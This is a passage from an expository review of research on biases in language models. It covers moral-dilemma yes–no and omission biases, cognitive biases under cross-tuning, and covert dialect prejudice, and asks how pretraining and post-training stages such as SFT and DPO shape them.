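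The share of dilemmas with two "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Random answers would give 25%. The share was lower for larger models in all three families that allowed a comparison. In Llama 3.1, for example, it fell from 49.1% at 8 billion parameters to 11.0% at 70 billion. The researchers had selected dilemmas that divide moral philosophies, which raised the average from about 17% to 30%. Inaction was always the "no" answer, as in the first and third rows of the table above, so the test cannot separate an omission bias from a yes–no bias.

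The preference for "no" might have nothing to do with morality. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid, and concluded that in English they favor "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. But the models may have favored disagreement rather than the word "no". In Braun's counts, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option, for example "valid", 2,915 times when the answer options were neutral. A consistent model would have answered "no" equally often when asked "Do you disagree?", but Llama did so only 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" to that question less often than they had chosen the first neutral option.

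Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a test that can separate such causes. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and asked both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the options and, in some tests, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The resulting scale runs from −1 (always answering "no") to +1 (always answering "yes").

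Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the options on the page for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that verdict was approval or opposition. A bias toward the word "no" may have offset this preference in the ordinary test.

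Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions correlated closely with the models' ratings of the same actions on a numerical scale (median 0.87). Much of the yes–no bias may therefore come from requiring a one-word answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

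### Llama before and after chatbot training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which was trained to predict people's choices in experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two showed neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

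The study does not show whether demonstrations or comparisons produced the biases, because Meta's chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, and the researchers did not test a checkpoint between the two. Centaur also learned by imitation but did not show these biases, so further training on demonstrations does not produce them by itself. They might come from example answers written in an assistant's voice, or from comparisons.

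Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. The format of the data supports this, since a comparison contains two answers to the same prompt and an inconsistency appears only between answers to different prompts. An annotator who sees "No, I wouldn't cancel the email" can't know that the model would also have advised against writing it. A contractor's example answer has the same limitation because it responds to only one prompt.

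The pretrained model's result is harder to interpret. It showed no omission bias, even though it had learned to imitate the writing of people, who do have one. Perhaps the text does not contain the bias in a form the model could learn. But a base model that answers dilemmas almost at random would also look unbiased, even if it had a slight bias that later training could strengthen.

Testing checkpoints can separate the effects of the training stages, and in one such test a preference first appeared with comparisons. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a user message saying that a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result. Base models mostly treated the coin as fair. After post-training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the harmless side a probability of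 about 83%, so a desirable preference had led to a prediction error.

In the chat version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, this bias was absent after SFT and jumped at the DPO stage. It never appeared in a reasoning version trained through the same sequence of stages. The chat version's DPO data compared conversational answers, while the reasoning version's contrasted a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's. Nguyen suggests this difference explains the result. That is plausible but untested, since the two versions also learned from different demonstrations.

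### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues reported in 2023 that instruction-tuned models often show stronger *cognitive biases* (systematic errors of reasoning like those found in people) than their base models. This suggested that fine-tuning was the cause, but comparing a model before and after fine-tuning cannot show whether the same fine-tuning would produce the same biases in a different base model.

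Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models, which they call *cross-tuning*. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B each on both Tülu 2, a dataset of conversations, and Flan, a collection of language tasks. They repeated each combination with three random seeds to measure the influence of chance.

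The researchers then tested 32 biases. To test for *anchoring*, for example, they asked each model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after a question that mentioned 74%. The bias score, from −1 to 1, measures how far the irrelevant number shifts the answer. Each model had a profile of 32 scores, and they checked whether profiles were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same fine-tuning data.

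The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated groups are, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 for random groups. The result held in comparisons of individual scenarios, and again in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on shared datasets. Reward models similarly keep some of the values of the models they start from.

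Silhouette scores can go up to 1, so even the better grouping was loose. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining text, so "pretraining" here means everything about the base model. Most of the tests were about decisions at work, such as a quality manager's decisions in the semiconductor industry, although some covered stereotyping and favoritism toward one's own group. The experiment did not include preference optimization, so it compares the base model only with demonstrations.

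### How text can plant a bias that later training enlarges

Cheung and colleagues trace the biases they studied to fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues trace theirs to pretraining. Both could be right, because Cheung and colleagues asked when a bias becomes visible in one model, and Itzhak and colleagues asked what determines the pattern of biases across several models.

In their tests of *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, fine-tuning made the bias visible, but its direction depended mostly on the base model. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, OLMo at 0.04 and T5 at −0.03. The original fine-tuning moved OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50. After the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo-based models still scored below zero and most T5-based models above it.

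Greater certainty alone could have this effect. Suppose one base model chooses inaction in 55% of dilemmas and another in 45%, which correspond to log-odds of 0.2 and −0.2. A small test could easily miss such slight leanings. Yao and colleagues found that post-training widens the gap between a model's first and second choices. If it multiplied these log-odds by ten, the first model would choose inaction 88% of the time and the second 12%. The same training would have turned the models' existing leanings into opposite biases.

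This account fits the omission bias less well. If post-training only enlarged small leanings, some models would probably end up favoring action, unless all the base models leaned the same way. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested came from three developers and favored inaction on average. Either similar pretraining text gave them a similar leaning, or their developers' post-training pushed them in the same direction.

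Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed a simpler kind of bias through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They used 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, posing each one 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios. When asked directly for a random popular butterfly, the SFT checkpoint always chose the monarch, and it still did so in 93% of scenarios, such as choosing one for a birthday invitation. They call this bias *deep*. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct requests but in only 13% of scenarios, so they call that bias *shallow*.

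Deep biases appeared in 9.8% of requests in the base model, 10.8% after SFT and 12.6% in the final model. Shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then 38.9%. The deepest biases in the SFT checkpoint matched the base model's favorite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest. Many of the persistent biases therefore came from pretraining, while later stages mostly added ones that depended on wording. But a choice counted as biased only if the model made it more than 65% of the time, so some apparently new biases were probably old leanings that had grown past this threshold. Preferring a butterfly is also much simpler than forming a moral judgment, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much of an omission bias or a prejudice comes from pretraining.

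### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Social psychologists have long used indirect methods to study prejudice, because people can hide it when asked directly. In the *matched-guise test*, which dates from 1960, participants hear the same message in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. Since only the accent changes, any difference in their answers reflects their attitudes to people with those accents.

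Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test for language models in 2024. They measured *overt* bias with prompts that name a racial group and *covert* bias with prompts that indicate race only through dialect. They found that models trained with RLHF appeared to have the strongest covert biases against speakers of African American English. Because they tested finished models, which differ in many ways, they could not establish that RLHF was the cause.

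Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained models themselves. They measured covert bias with pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard American English. Each tweet went into a prompt such as "He says '…'. He is", and the researchers recorded the probability of various traits as the next word. The association score of a trait $t$ is

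$$q(t) = \text{average of}\;\log\frac{p(t \mid \text{African American English})}{p(t \mid \text{standard English})}$$

For example, if "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the first tweet and 0.1% after the second, the pair would contribute log 2, or 0.69. The researchers then checked whether people consider the traits linked to each dialect favorable, and how prestigious the jobs linked to each dialect are.

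They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the HH-RLHF comparisons with each of three methods: DPO, *odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO) and *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO). ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and penalizes the rejected one. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

None of the three methods changed the overall pattern of covert associations, though overt ones changed more easily. Before and after training, the model linked both very favorable and very unfavorable traits to African American English and neutral traits to standard English. Two other preference datasets and longer training also made little difference. When the tweets in the two dialects had different content, nearly every model also linked African American English to less prestigious jobs, though the subjects of the tweets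 could explain part of that.

### Why fine-tuning may harden a bias

In another version of the experiment, Barnhart and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 100,000 example answers before applying DPO. The table shows the average change in association scores, with the standard deviation across traits or jobs after the ± sign.

| What the researchers measured | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
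| Traits, tweets with the same meaning | 0.175 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, tweets with different meanings | −0.026 ± 0.201 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, race named | −0.365 ± 0.232 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Jobs, tweets with the same meaning | −0.022 ± 0.074 | 0.077 ± 0.009 |
| Jobs, tweets with different meanings | −0.239 ± 0.309 | 0.081 ± 0.013 |
| Jobs, race named | 0.190 ± 0.796 | −0.025 ± 0.019 |

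The standard deviations matter most here because if every trait's score rises by the same amount, a model still links the same traits more strongly to one dialect than others. With SFT first, the standard deviation was much smaller in all six rows, so the relative associations hardly changed. The researchers conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases.

DPO may change prejudice less after SFT simply because it changes everything less. Without SFT, DPO also has to teach the base model to answer as an assistant, which is a large change. The comparison also used only one base model and one set of example answers. Mistral's trait associations changed little under DPO even without SFT, so something other than fine-tuning can also make a bias hard to change.

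The choice of comparisons may matter more than the order of training. Few HH-RLHF pairs are likely to differ in how they treat speakers of a dialect, so DPO on them would leave a prejudice largely unchanged. Barnhart and colleagues also tried translating HH-RLHF into African American English, which moved the scores toward that dialect on average but left the overall pattern in place. This may be because translating both answers in a pair doesn't show the model which one treats the speaker fairly. Pairs in which one answer is dismissive because of the user's dialect would be a more direct test.

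### Removing, hiding and exaggerating a failing

Training has removed a failing only if the failing no longer appears in direct or indirect tests. If only the direct test results improve, training has hidden the failing. If the failing grows beyond its level in the base model or in people, training has exaggerated it.

The biases that Cheung and colleagues found fit exaggeration best. The omission bias was stronger in chat models than in people, and the pretrained Llama didn't show it. The evidence on covert racial bias supports persistence. Hofmann and colleagues' results suggested that RLHF might make this bias worse, but it stayed mostly the same in the controlled experiments. Those experiments don't clearly show hiding either, because the traits that models most strongly associated with African Americans were still unfavorable when the prompt named the group.

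A model with less of one bias can also have more of the opposite bias. Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt to reduce omission bias. When asked to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle first, models on average answered "no" to both versions of a dilemma less often, but they answered "yes" to both more often, which favors action whatever the result. Asking models to argue against their first answer increased omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias of the eight models, but it answered "yes" to both versions 22.7% of the time. It preferred the same outcome in both versions in only 71.0% of dilemmas, compared with 84.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

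It isn't always clear that a developer should remove a bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases a model should keep is itself an ethical choice, because people's mental shortcuts often serve them well. Some preference for inaction is reasonable when an adviser has heard only one side of a quarrel and a confession can't be undone. It is much harder to defend advice that changes when the user asks "Should I keep it from my partner?" instead of "Should I tell my partner?"
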